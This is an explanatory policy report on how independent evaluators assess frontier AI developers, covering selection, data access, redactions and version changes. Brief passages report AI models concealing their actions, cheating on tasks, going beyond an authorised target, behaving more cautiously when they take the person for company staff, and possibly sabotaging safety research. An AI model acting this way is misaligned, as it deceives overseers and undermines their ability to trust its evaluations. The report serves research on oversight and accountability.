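The table shows who would pick the evaluator under each rule and whether anyone could reject a particular pick. It leaves out insurance and pooled funding because either could work with several ways of choosing an evaluator.

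| Rule | Status | Who picks | Who could reject the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits start in 2028 | Developer | Nobody, if the auditor meets the conditions |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Developer | Nobody in advance |
| AI Evaluator Forum's letter | Voluntary | Developer | Nobody |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law; no duty to hire an evaluator | Developer | State can remove an auditor from the register or end a verifier's designation |
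| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Bill | Developer | Nobody, if the auditor meets the conditions |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Bill | Developer, from the licensed pool | Under Secretary can revoke a licence, but has no express veto over an appointment |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Law | Commission | Developer has no vote |

Licensing gives government a say in who may work as a verifier, but not in which verifier evaluates a particular developer. A verifier might deserve its licence and still be the wrong choice for one company, for example because it usually views that company's main safety method favourably. Revoking the licence would be far too severe a response, so in practice the appointment would stand.

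The federal bill would need only a small change to provide for agreed selection. A developer could propose three licensed verifiers, and the Under Secretary could choose one or reject them all. After two failed rounds, the Under Secretary could appoint one from the pool. The European Commission and merging companies choose a trustee in roughly this way. The bill lets the Under Secretary make any other rules "reasonably necessary" to run the licensing system. An official might try to use that power to introduce a veto, but a developer could argue in court that Congress had given the choice to developers.

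The federal bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning audits and independent verification of catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, which names the Illinois law among the bill's targets. If Congress passed the bill as it stands, states could probably no longer pass laws giving themselves a say in who evaluates frontier developers, which makes the details of the federal bill more important.

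## What can an evaluator conclude when the developer holds most of the data?

An evaluator can say what the evidence it received supports. Whether that conclusion holds for the whole system or company depends on the evidence it did not receive, and the developer usually decides which evidence to share. So even an evaluator chosen fairly by both sides can report accurately on a misleading selection of records.

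### What only the developer knows

Anyone can test a released model, but at the start of an evaluation only the developer has:

- the training data and history, including whether it penalised the model for writing down bad intentions, which may have taught the model to hide them
- the results of its internal tests, including those it chose not to publish
- its logs of incidents and staff complaints
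- its unreleased models
- the full list of records that exist.

Public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

Data on unreleased models can change an evaluator's conclusion considerably. In November 2026 METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The study drew on data from three models that finished training between July and October, known to outsiders only as Models 2, 3 and 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* With only the public models, an analyst could argue that the pace of progress had not changed apart from a single jump, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). With the internal models included,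 METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7. METR explained that its figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The list of records is the hardest item to obtain, because an evaluator cannot ask for a document it has never heard of. Suppose a developer keeps one incident log for its public products and another for the AI agents its own staff use. An evaluator that asks for "the incident log" may receive the first, find little in it, and never learn that the second exists.

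### Should outsiders treat silence as bad news?

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that buyers should assume the worst of a seller who keeps quiet about quality. The same argument can be made about developers. Suppose every developer has run a test that puts the risk from its system at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% or 5%, each equally likely. A developer can publish its result or say nothing, but it cannot lie.

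In a simple example, five developers have measured risks of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. If outsiders assume that a silent developer has the average risk of 3%, the developers with 1% and 2% will publish to look better. The average among those still silent is then 4%, so the developer with 3% also publishes. That raises the average to 4.5%, and the developer with 4% publishes too. Only the developer with 5% has no reason to publish, so outsiders can assume that a silent developer's result is 5%.

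The argument fails if outsiders don't know whether a developer has a result to publish. Suppose only half of developers have run the test, and nobody outside knows which half. The untested developers have to stay silent, and their average risk is 3%. Developers with results of 4% or 5% can now hide among them:

average risk of the silent group = (0.5 × 3% + 0.2 × 4.5%) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 3.4%

The 0.5 is the share of developers that haven't run the test, and the 0.2 is the share that have run it and are hiding a result of 4% or 5%. A developer with a 3% result still publishes, but one with a 5% result can stay silent and outsiders will estimate its risk at 3.4%. If 90% of developers have run the test, outsiders estimate a silent developer's risk at about 4.3%, so only those with a 5% result gain from silence. Outsiders therefore benefit from knowing which tests a developer has run, even if they never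 see the results.

The argument is also weaker when a developer has good reasons for secrecy. If a developer never discloses how it trains its models, outsiders can't infer anything about a particular training run from its silence.

Outsiders also can't draw conclusions from a company's silence unless they notice it. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR let companies withdraw without any announcement at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. If a fifth company had joined and then left after a bad private report, readers would have had no reason to suspect it. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

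### Sampling from an incomplete export

Evaluators often have too many records to read, so they read a sample. Suppose a developer has 10,000 transcripts of its AI agents at work, and 100 of them show a fault, such as an agent concealing what it did. The evaluator reads 300 at random. Each faulty transcript has a 3% chance of being in the sample, so:

chance of finding at least one ≈ 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

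Now suppose that the developer's export leaves out 90 of the 100 faulty transcripts. The evaluator receives 9,910 transcripts, 10 of them faulty, and again reads 300 at random:

chance of finding at least one ≈ 1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%

The evaluator has made no mistake in either case. If it finds nothing in the second case, it can fairly say that the fault probably affects fewer than 1% of the transcripts it received. The fault actually affects about 0.1% of the transcripts in the export, but about 1% of those in the complete record.

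The evaluator could make up for the gap by reading more transcripts, but would need to read more than 2,500 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten that remain. If the export had left out all 100, the evaluator would find none even by reading every transcript in it.

The omission may be accidental. For example, an export tool might skip any run that crashed, and the fault might often cause crashes. The engineer who made the export could then honestly say that they had removed nothing.

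An evaluator can sometimes detect missing transcripts by comparing sources. Suppose staff say that about 100 of the developer's 10,000 transcripts show a fault, and the evaluator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the export omits 90 of those 100. If the evaluator then samples 300 transcripts from the export and finds no faults, that chance should rise to about 64%, because a sample with no faults would be unusual if the export were complete.

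These figures also hold only if the evaluator spots every fault it reads. METR and Redwood initially had two days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. An evaluator that is short of time can miss faults, which makes an incomplete export harder to detect. If it notices only half of the faults it reads, the 95% in the first example falls to about 78%, and the 26% in the second to about 14%.

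### Levels of access

Evaluators and developers often say that an evaluator had "access" without saying to what. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to the model, information about the model, and time, then defines three levels of access.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Information about the model | When it might be enough |
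|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: ask questions and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: see all of the internals and train the model further | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

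Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies should give evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code does not define "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues match their access levels to phrases in the Code, treating AL1 as current best practice, AL2 as the state of the art and AL3 as more innovative.

More access can correct both underestimates and overestimates of a model's dangers. An evaluator limited to the public version of a model may miss a dangerous ability because the developer's safeguards block the answers that would reveal it. Limits on the number of questions can also leave the evaluator with too few results for reliable statistics. An evaluator with little time or context may instead overstate a danger because it cannot repeat a test that gave a strange result or find out what caused that result.

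The time evaluators get to test a model also varies. Some get none before release, while others get more than 20 working days. Apollo and the AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Levels of assurance

An evaluator could have white-box access and still not know whether the developer gave it the right model or told it about every relevant test. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve:

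- **AAL-1** is the peak of current practice and the recommended starting point for frontier AI generally. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and assesses risks across the whole company.
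- **AAL-3** would require the auditor to take still fewer assumptions for granted. It is not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out deception by the company on any point that matters. It is not yet feasible either.

In the sampling example, an auditor at the lowest level would mostly have to trust the developer's claim that the export was complete. An auditor at the highest level could rule out that somebody had deliberately removed the 90 transcripts. Nobody can yet do this for a frontier developer, so a careful evaluator should say that its conclusions assume the developer has not seriously misled it.

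The scale could also keep people from trusting an evaluation more than its evidence justifies. People sometimes called METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude an audit, but *Clarifying METR's auditing role* rejects that description. METR did that work under nondisclosure agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it found and without the access it needed.

### What the embedded teams can see

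The embedded teams have much better access than METR had then, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms differ a lot. Reuters reports Anthropic's exclusions, and thezvi reproduces OpenAI's description of what each assessor will receive.

| Team | What it may see | What is excluded | Contact with staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk assessment teams see them | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anthropic encourages staff to share information |
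| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, including unreleased ones and versions saved during training; relevant training data, test results and monitoring records | Anything OpenAI withholds as infeasible to provide, a security risk or intellectual property | Staff on a list OpenAI approves |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, including unreleased ones; alignment tests, their results and documents supporting the safety case | Anything OpenAI has not approved in advance | Researchers whom OpenAI approves |
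| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Other training runs | OpenAI's description mentions none |

METR starts with broad access at Anthropic, apart from a list of exclusions, while the assessors at OpenAI start with access only to the items on a list. Broad access is much better for discovering which records exist. An evaluator who can look through internal systems may come across a second incident log, but one who receives a selection has to guess that the log exists and ask for it.

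The two companies also have different rules for conversations between employees and evaluators. Anthropic tells employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, UA.News reports. If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio.

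A company-approved list of interviewees can affect interviews just as an incomplete export affects transcripts. Suppose five of a company's 100 engineers know about a serious problem. An evaluator who interviews 15 engineers at random has a 56% chance of meeting at least one of the five. If the approved list leaves out four of them, the chance falls to about 16%. The company might have left them out innocently, for instance because they were busy fixing the problem. The omitted engineers could still approach the evaluator, but an engineer who is afraid of their manager's reaction may not want the company involved.

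Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told the broadcaster that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. She also objected that no assessor can use OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees message one another. An evaluator who saw a message there mentioning an unfamiliar test or incident could ask for the record of it.

Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI must also approve each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it is not a neutral source. But if its account is right, OpenAI has some control over who does the evaluation even after picking the organisation. A developer could use that power to keep out an evaluator's strictest researcher, although it may also need to check individuals for security reasons.

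According to thezvi, the three dismissed OpenAI researchers argue that this structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. Mikita Balesni wrote that in his last week he had watched outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access, although Altman had publicly promised them employee-like access. He asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening, and nobody had a good answer. The researchers have a personal dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support their main point about access.

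OpenAI replied to Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and can use a set process to get statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims. According to ITPro, the access also includes source code and discussions with the engineers responsible. This may be enough to answer a narrow question about a single training run, but it is much less useful for finding a problem that neither side thought to put in the agreement.

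Broad access can give evaluators more material than they can read. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, because they would receive as much material as employees do and spend most of their time keeping up with it. He offered no figures, and METR can choose the most important areas instead of reading everything. Still, the material they leave unread could matter as much as anything the company withholds, so their report should say which areas they did not reach.

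### What a refused attestation tells readers

If OpenAI declines to attest to (formally confirm) something an employee told Apollo, readers may learn only that it declined. How much they can infer from this depends on how often the company refuses to confirm harmless statements. Suppose a third of the true statements an assessor submits are damaging, and the company declines to confirm 90% of the damaging ones and, out of caution or lack of time, 30% of the harmless ones. A refused statement then has a 60% chance of being damaging, up from a third, so readers should be more worried than before but cannot assume the statement is damaging.

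If the company declined only 5% of harmless statements, there would be a 90% chance that a statement it declined was damaging. An assessor could therefore help readers by reporting how many attestations it asked for, how many the company gave, and the reason for each refusal. Reporting only that the company declined some requests would be of little use.

### How redactions affect a conclusion

METR's November study shows how much of an evaluator's report may not reach the public. METR spent 11 weeks on it and says it had unprecedented access. According to thezvi, METR interviewed about 15 key employees and received data on computing power, training methods and the scores of unreleased models. The agreed scope of the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused to provide relevant information in a few cases.

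METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything in it, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers how much access it had received, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. These terms were weaker than those of METR's embedded team, which Anthropic treats as a separate project.

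METR kept its main conclusion despite the redactions, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but readers lost much of the evidence for it. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the redactions also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates. METR's team disagreed somewhat about the acceleration, and outsiders now have less evidence to judge who was right.

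The clearest loss for readers is the analysis of bottlenecks to further progress, which Anthropic redacted. METR wrote that it had seen no evidence of a bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data, that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this view because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Without the analysis, readers cannot check METR's conclusion.

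According to Infobae, the study warns that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. The warning is right, and this reliance makes conflicts of interest more important. Bak-Coleman's complaint that one evaluator on the study was discussing a job with Anthropic would matter less if outsiders could repeat the analysis.

Redactions do not always make a developer look better. thezvi thinks METR was implying that the evidence it could not publish made a stronger case for acceleration than the evidence it could. If so, a reader who relied on the public evidence rather than METR's overall judgement might underestimate the acceleration. An evaluator should therefore base its published conclusion on everything it saw and say how much of that conclusion the public evidence can support.

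### How METR marks claims it could not check

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports separate what METR verified from what Anthropic told it. In its 2025 review, METR graded the adequacy of each claim's information separately from its reasoning. An information grade of "sufficient" meant that any gaps were unlikely to affect the report's main conclusion. "Non-critical" meant at least one significant gap that METR did not think changed that conclusion, and "critical" meant a gap severe enough to make METR disagree with the conclusion.

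For example, Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of the actions a model would need to take to sabotage safety research or poison the training data of later models. METR graded the information for both routes to harm as non-critical. It noted that existing systems could conceivably carry out this kind of sabotage if a company took no precautions, but still agreed that the risk at Anthropic was low.

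METR also asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist, which set out the assumptions that METR's own assessment would need. Among other things, Anthropic had to say whether:

- it had trained the model in a way that would silently hide a relevant ability
- METR had enough access to draw out the model's best performance
- METR lacked any information that researchers would consider essential.

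METR asked that Anthropic's employees be able to see the completed checklist, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers. Readers can therefore see which assumptions it wanted to check, but not whether Anthropic confirmed each one.

Anthropic estimated how much more "effective compute" it used for Claude Opus 4 than for an earlier model. Effective compute is the amount of computation a model's performance would have required with a fixed set of methods. Anthropic explained parts of its calculation, but METR wrote that it could not directly check the accuracy of the estimates. Anthropic also redacted them from its public report. METR said that these estimates and some details of the difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were the only redactions that mattered to its assessment of the claims.

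METR judged Anthropic's redactions on four points: what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's was reasonable, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers could trust that the rest of the text was intact. METR also persuaded Anthropic to publish a summary of some of the removed material.

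Claims that nothing had happened were harder to assess. Anthropic told METR that it had received no reports from staff of sabotage-related breaches of its safety policy. METR recorded this as Anthropic's statement rather than as a finding. It also advised Anthropic to work harder at finding and documenting incidents, and to share them with reviewers, because a claim to have found no worrying incidents is only as reliable as the search for them.

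METR's 2026 reviews continue the practice of disclosing where a judgement relies on non-public evidence. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists what it drew on from METR's previous review, including five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, so readers know what kind of evidence was used even though they can't see it.

METR's Frontier Risk Report opens with a standard statement that, except where noted, no company redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. However, METR explained that it had decided what counted as important. Companies had removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, and METR did not mention these individually. METR had also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. It admitted that its need for good relationships with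 the companies had influenced such judgement calls, including how hard it resisted redactions.

The statement is still useful, because a developer that made an important redaction would risk the evaluator publicly noting an exception. But an evaluator that depends on the developer's cooperation may be reluctant to call a redaction important. An agreed outside party could check whether the redactions are important by comparing the full and public versions, without repeating the evaluation.

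### When developers have good reasons to withhold

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold information from the public, and some of these apply to evaluators too. Customers have not agreed to let outsiders read their conversations. A company that had to share its lawyers' advice would struggle to defend itself in court. Details of how a safety filter works could help somebody get around it. Anthropic also gave a safety reason for its redactions in November. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that publishing what was driving the acceleration would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

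This argument is reasonable, but it also protects Anthropic's commercial position, as McCandlish acknowledged. Outsiders cannot tell from the redacted report how much of the missing material would have helped a rival.

Sharing data with evaluators carries more specific risks. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator could use the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words to work out details of the model's design. An evaluator that works for several developers might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Supervising visiting evaluators also takes up staff time that the developer may need for other work.

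Most of these risks call for careful handling, and only some justify refusing the evaluator access altogether. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, records of which files each evaluator opens, and rooms where evaluators can read documents but not remove them. They also mention software that lets evaluators analyse a model's internals without having a copy of it. Some of the more advanced tools are still too slow or awkward for routine use at this scale.

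A company can also limit how many people see confidential material. In 2025 Anthropic first shared its draft report with a small team at METR and only later let that team discuss it with the rest of METR's core staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing some material only to part of the audit team, who would work on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The company's board and, in some cases, a regulator would receive the full report, while the public would read a redacted version.

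### Closing the gap

The evaluator can draw its own sample. In the transcript example, it would first obtain a list of all 10,000 transcripts from the system that created them, then choose 300 at random and request them. The sample would have about a 94% chance of including at least one of the 90 transcripts that the export left out. The developer would then have to produce any missing transcript in the sample or explain why it could not. A simple count would also help, since the system recorded 10,000 runs and the export contains only 9,910. The method depends on an accurate list, so the evaluator also needs to understand how the system creates and deletes records.

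A senior employee of the developer can sign a statement that the evidence is complete. The statement should list the records searched, the period covered, and anything left out, because "we have provided all relevant information" is too vague to prove false. Signing gives the employee a reason to check, and a false statement might have legal consequences. A signature does not protect against honest mistakes, such as Anthropic's first answer to METR about training pressure on its model's written reasoning.

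Private interviews can reveal records that nobody listed. They work best if the evaluator chooses whom to invite from a complete staff list and managers do not learn who accepted. METR managed one interview in 2025. More would provide better evidence, but only if they included the people with the most relevant knowledge. The developer should also promise not to punish staff for what they say, and tell them beforehand which secrets they may not discuss, so that they don't have to guess.

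Finally, the evaluator can publish a list of what it asked for and did not get. Each entry would describe the record in general terms and give the developer's reason for withholding it. In the earlier example, a developer with a 5% risk could pass for one with a 3.4% risk because outsiders didn't know whether it had run the test. If the evaluator published the refusal, outsiders would know that the result existed, and the developer would lose most of the protection it got from their uncertainty.

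Such a list might be unfair to a developer with a good reason for refusing. The developer could show the record to a government institute or another party that both sides trust, and that party would report only whether the reason was sound. If the developer refused that as well, readers could reasonably give it less benefit of the doubt.

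## What is a finding worth after the system has changed?

A finding applies to the exact version of the system that the evaluator tested. Once the developer changes the system, the finding holds only if the change doesn't affect the answer to the evaluator's question. For example, a finding about whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon would still hold after a redesign of the chat window, but perhaps not after further training on chemistry papers.

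### What can change

The model is only one part of the system that people use, and a change to any part can make the deployed version behave differently from the tested one.

| Part | Example of a change | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | The developer trains the model further on computer security | The model gains abilities or habits it lacked |
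| System instructions, the standing text a model receives before each conversation | The developer tells the model to finish tasks without asking permission | The model takes steps it used to check first |
| Tools | The model gets a web browser or a payment account | It can carry out a plan it could previously only describe |
| Safeguards | The developer loosens a filter that was blocking harmless requests | Some harmful answers get through too |
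| Surrounding software | The software starts saving the model's notes between steps | The model can complete longer tasks |
| Users | A product for security specialists opens to the public | People make requests that nobody tested |
| Computing budget | The model gets ten times longer to think | It solves harder problems |

A finding can also go out of date while the system stays the same, because a better testing method may reveal an ability that the first evaluator missed. In the EU's Code of Practice, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* treats this as a reason to redo a risk assessment.

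A model may also treat evaluators differently from other users. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 study in which Transluce kept the tasks the same but changed who the model thought it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people they took for AI company staff. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones do not. If a model takes an evaluator for company staff, the evaluator might therefore see slightly more cautious behaviour than the public does.

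### How much the surrounding software can matter

In September 2026 ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests general problem-solving, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games whose rules the player has to work out. It published two sets of results on the same day. Astra's best score was 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that uses OpenAI's own memory features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

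With the standard software, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The adapter also kept Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next and compressed long histories to save space. The two best scores came from different reasoning settings, but the gap between the standard software and the adapter is large at every setting.

| Reasoning setting | Standard software | OpenAI adapter |
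|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Raising the reasoning setting from low to maximum added 45 points with the standard software and less than one point with the adapter. An evaluator who had measured the setting's effect with one kind of software would have badly misjudged it with the other. Testing each change separately is therefore not enough, but testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because seven parts with two options each give 128 versions.

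OpenAI had found a similar gap with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with ARC Prize's software and 38.3% after OpenAI turned on the two memory features. OpenAI argued that the higher score better reflects real use because ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, use both features. ARC Prize uses the same simple software for every developer's model to make comparisons fair. Both choices are reasonable, and ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

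Readers can easily mix up the two. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article from the technology news site TNW, reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though Sol's score came from the standard software. TNW admitted making the same comparison. With the standard software, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%.

ARC-AGI-3 may exaggerate how much software matters, because its games depend heavily on remembering earlier moves. Better memory would add little to a single answer about chemistry, but it could matter a lot in a test of whether a model can break into a computer network, which also takes many steps. The choice of software gives developers another opportunity for selection bias. A developer advertising its model will prefer the software that produces the higher score, while one arguing that its model is too weak to be dangerous will prefer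 the software that produces the lower score.

### Documented gaps between versions

Outside evaluators had this problem with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project. OpenAI acknowledged, in a passage that METR quotes, that the testers never had the final version, which could take in more text at once and was better at solving problems. The testers also could not train the model further. OpenAI wrote that reliably judging GPT-4's riskier abilities would require testing the final version, but it published this caveat when it released the model.

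Developers sometimes argue that findings about an old model still apply to a new one because the two are similar. Anthropic argued in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 that its alignment was unlikely to be dramatically different. METR, which had seen confidential details of the training, thought the changes might be large enough that Opus 4.5's good behaviour gave no strong assurance about Opus 4.6. METR also found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5. However, it ran the two models on different infrastructure and checked them for cheating in different ways, so these counts are only weak evidence that Opus 4.6 cheats more.

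By the time METR finished its review, Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR said it would otherwise have been less confident that the risk was very low. Waiting until after release gave METR evidence that no earlier test could have provided, but a review finished that late cannot prevent harm in the first weeks.

METR (2026) reviewed the February and March versions of Anthropic's risk report and recommended the February review to readers, because it covered the report as METR originally received it. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March version's content, and promised another review if further changes materially affected its opinions. In the March review, METR moved the objections Anthropic had addressed into an appendix, so someone who read only that review's main text alongside the February report could miss problems still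 in that report.

SecureBio tries to reduce the gap before testing starts. Its policy is to assess pre-release versions as close as possible to what the developer will deploy, including the tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also asks for a version without safety filters, to find out what the model could do if somebody got around them. SecureBio publishes which versions it had and for how long, and corrects its reports if it finds an error or changes its mind. This policy cannot close the gap completely, because a developer may still be adjusting the safeguards when SecureBio finishes.

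Readers need these details to interpret a result. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the company's own results from a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Customers normally use Sol with those safeguards, so the 48% does not describe the deployed product. The comparison is also fair only if Astra was tested without safeguards too.

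### Fingerprints that tie a report to a version

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to create another file with the same fingerprint. The string does not reveal a large file's contents, so a developer can publish the fingerprint of its model weights without disclosing the weights.

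To tie a report to a version:

1. The developer sets aside the files that make up the tested version, including the weights, system instructions, safeguards and surrounding software.
2. The developer computes a fingerprint for each file while the evaluator watches.
3. The evaluator prints the fingerprints in its report.
4. Later, an inspector computes them again from the system in use and compares.

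Separate fingerprints for each part of the system are more useful than one for the whole because they show which part has changed. For instance, if the developer corrects a spelling mistake in the system instructions, readers can see that the weights are still the same.

The last step is the hardest when the model is closed. Anyone can check a model whose weights are public, but users of a closed model reach it over the internet and cannot see which file produces the answers. The developer could publish accurate fingerprints of the tested version and run a different one. An embedded evaluator could catch careless substitutions with surprise checks, but ruling out deliberate ones would take the kind of assurance that *Frontier AI Auditing* reserves for its highest level, which is not yet feasible.

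Fingerprints also cannot show whether a change matters. A developer may adjust its instructions and safeguards every week, and no report would stay valid for long if each adjustment voided it. The evaluator and the developer therefore need a rule for which changes require a new test.

### Listing in advance which changes need a new test

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code must write down the foreseeable conditions under which their case for a model's safety would no longer hold. They must update the case if one of these conditions occurs, or if they have other reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined it. The European Commission gives further training, new tools, a bigger computing budget, new uses and serious incidents as examples. If a company itself makes such a change, it must complete a full new risk assessment before releasing the changed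 model, though it can reuse any parts of the old one that still apply.

The weakness of this rule is that the company decides whether a change is material. If calling a change material would delay a launch, the company has a reason to call it minor.

To use the Code's exemption from outside evaluation for similarly safe models, a company compares the new model with a safe reference model. The new model must score at most negligibly higher on quick benchmarks and have no known differences likely to make it materially riskier. As ARC-AGI-3 showed, such benchmarks could miss a large gain in ability if the company runs them with the wrong software. The Code reduces this danger by requiring companies to test with software and tools like those they expect people to use.

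Whether an updated model needs a new evaluation also depends on which earlier model it is compared with. Suppose each update raises a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities by two points, and the rule requires a new evaluation after a rise of more than five. If the developer compares each version with the one before, ten updates can add 20 points without a new evaluation. If it compares each version with the last one that had a full evaluation, the third update requires a new one. The Code mostly takes the second approach. Its reference model must have been through a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, and few new frontier models will be weak enough to match one from before that date.

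Medical regulation gives an outside authority more control over the list. In the United States, a company applying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a medical device containing AI can include a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the company intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and their possible effects, according to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again each time. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out that the plan covers only the changes it specifies and that some modifications still require a new application.

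Suppose a company sells software that finds fractures in X-rays. Its plan might let it retrain the software on images from a new type of scanner, as long as the new version still finds at least 95% of the fractures in a fixed set of images. The task is narrow and experts can check the answers, so the company can say in advance what would count as a failure.

A frontier developer could write a similar plan for routine changes, such as new system instructions or a stricter filter, with tests that the evaluator has approved. This would work much less well for a major training run, because the developer cannot list abilities it does not expect. A sensible plan would therefore name the small changes that can go ahead after a quick check and require a new evaluation for everything else. The outside party should approve this list when the two sides agree on the evaluator, before either knows which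 changes the developer will want to make.

### Expiry dates and continuous monitoring

A finding with an expiry date stops being valid after a set period, even if nobody has reported a change. The Code comes close to this by requiring companies to update the risk report on their most capable models at least every six months. A company can skip the update if the model has not changed or counts as similar to a safe one, or if the company will release a more capable model within a month.

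Six months is a long time for a system that changes often. Suppose a developer makes an important change every 60 days on average, at random times. The chance that it has made none after *t* days is:

chance that the finding still applies = e^(−*t*/60)

This gives 61% after 30 days but 5% after 180. If an agreed list catches nine out of ten important changes, and the evaluator retests the system each time, the chance of getting through 180 days without a missed change is about 74%. An expiry date is therefore a poor substitute for such a list, but it limits how long a missed change can go unexamined.

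New models often arrive less than six months apart. METR published five evaluations covering OpenAI models in 2025, an average of 73 days apart, going by the dates in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. If findings expired after six months, they would rarely have expired before the next evaluation. An expiry date would matter more for older models, which some customers keep using after others have switched to newer ones.

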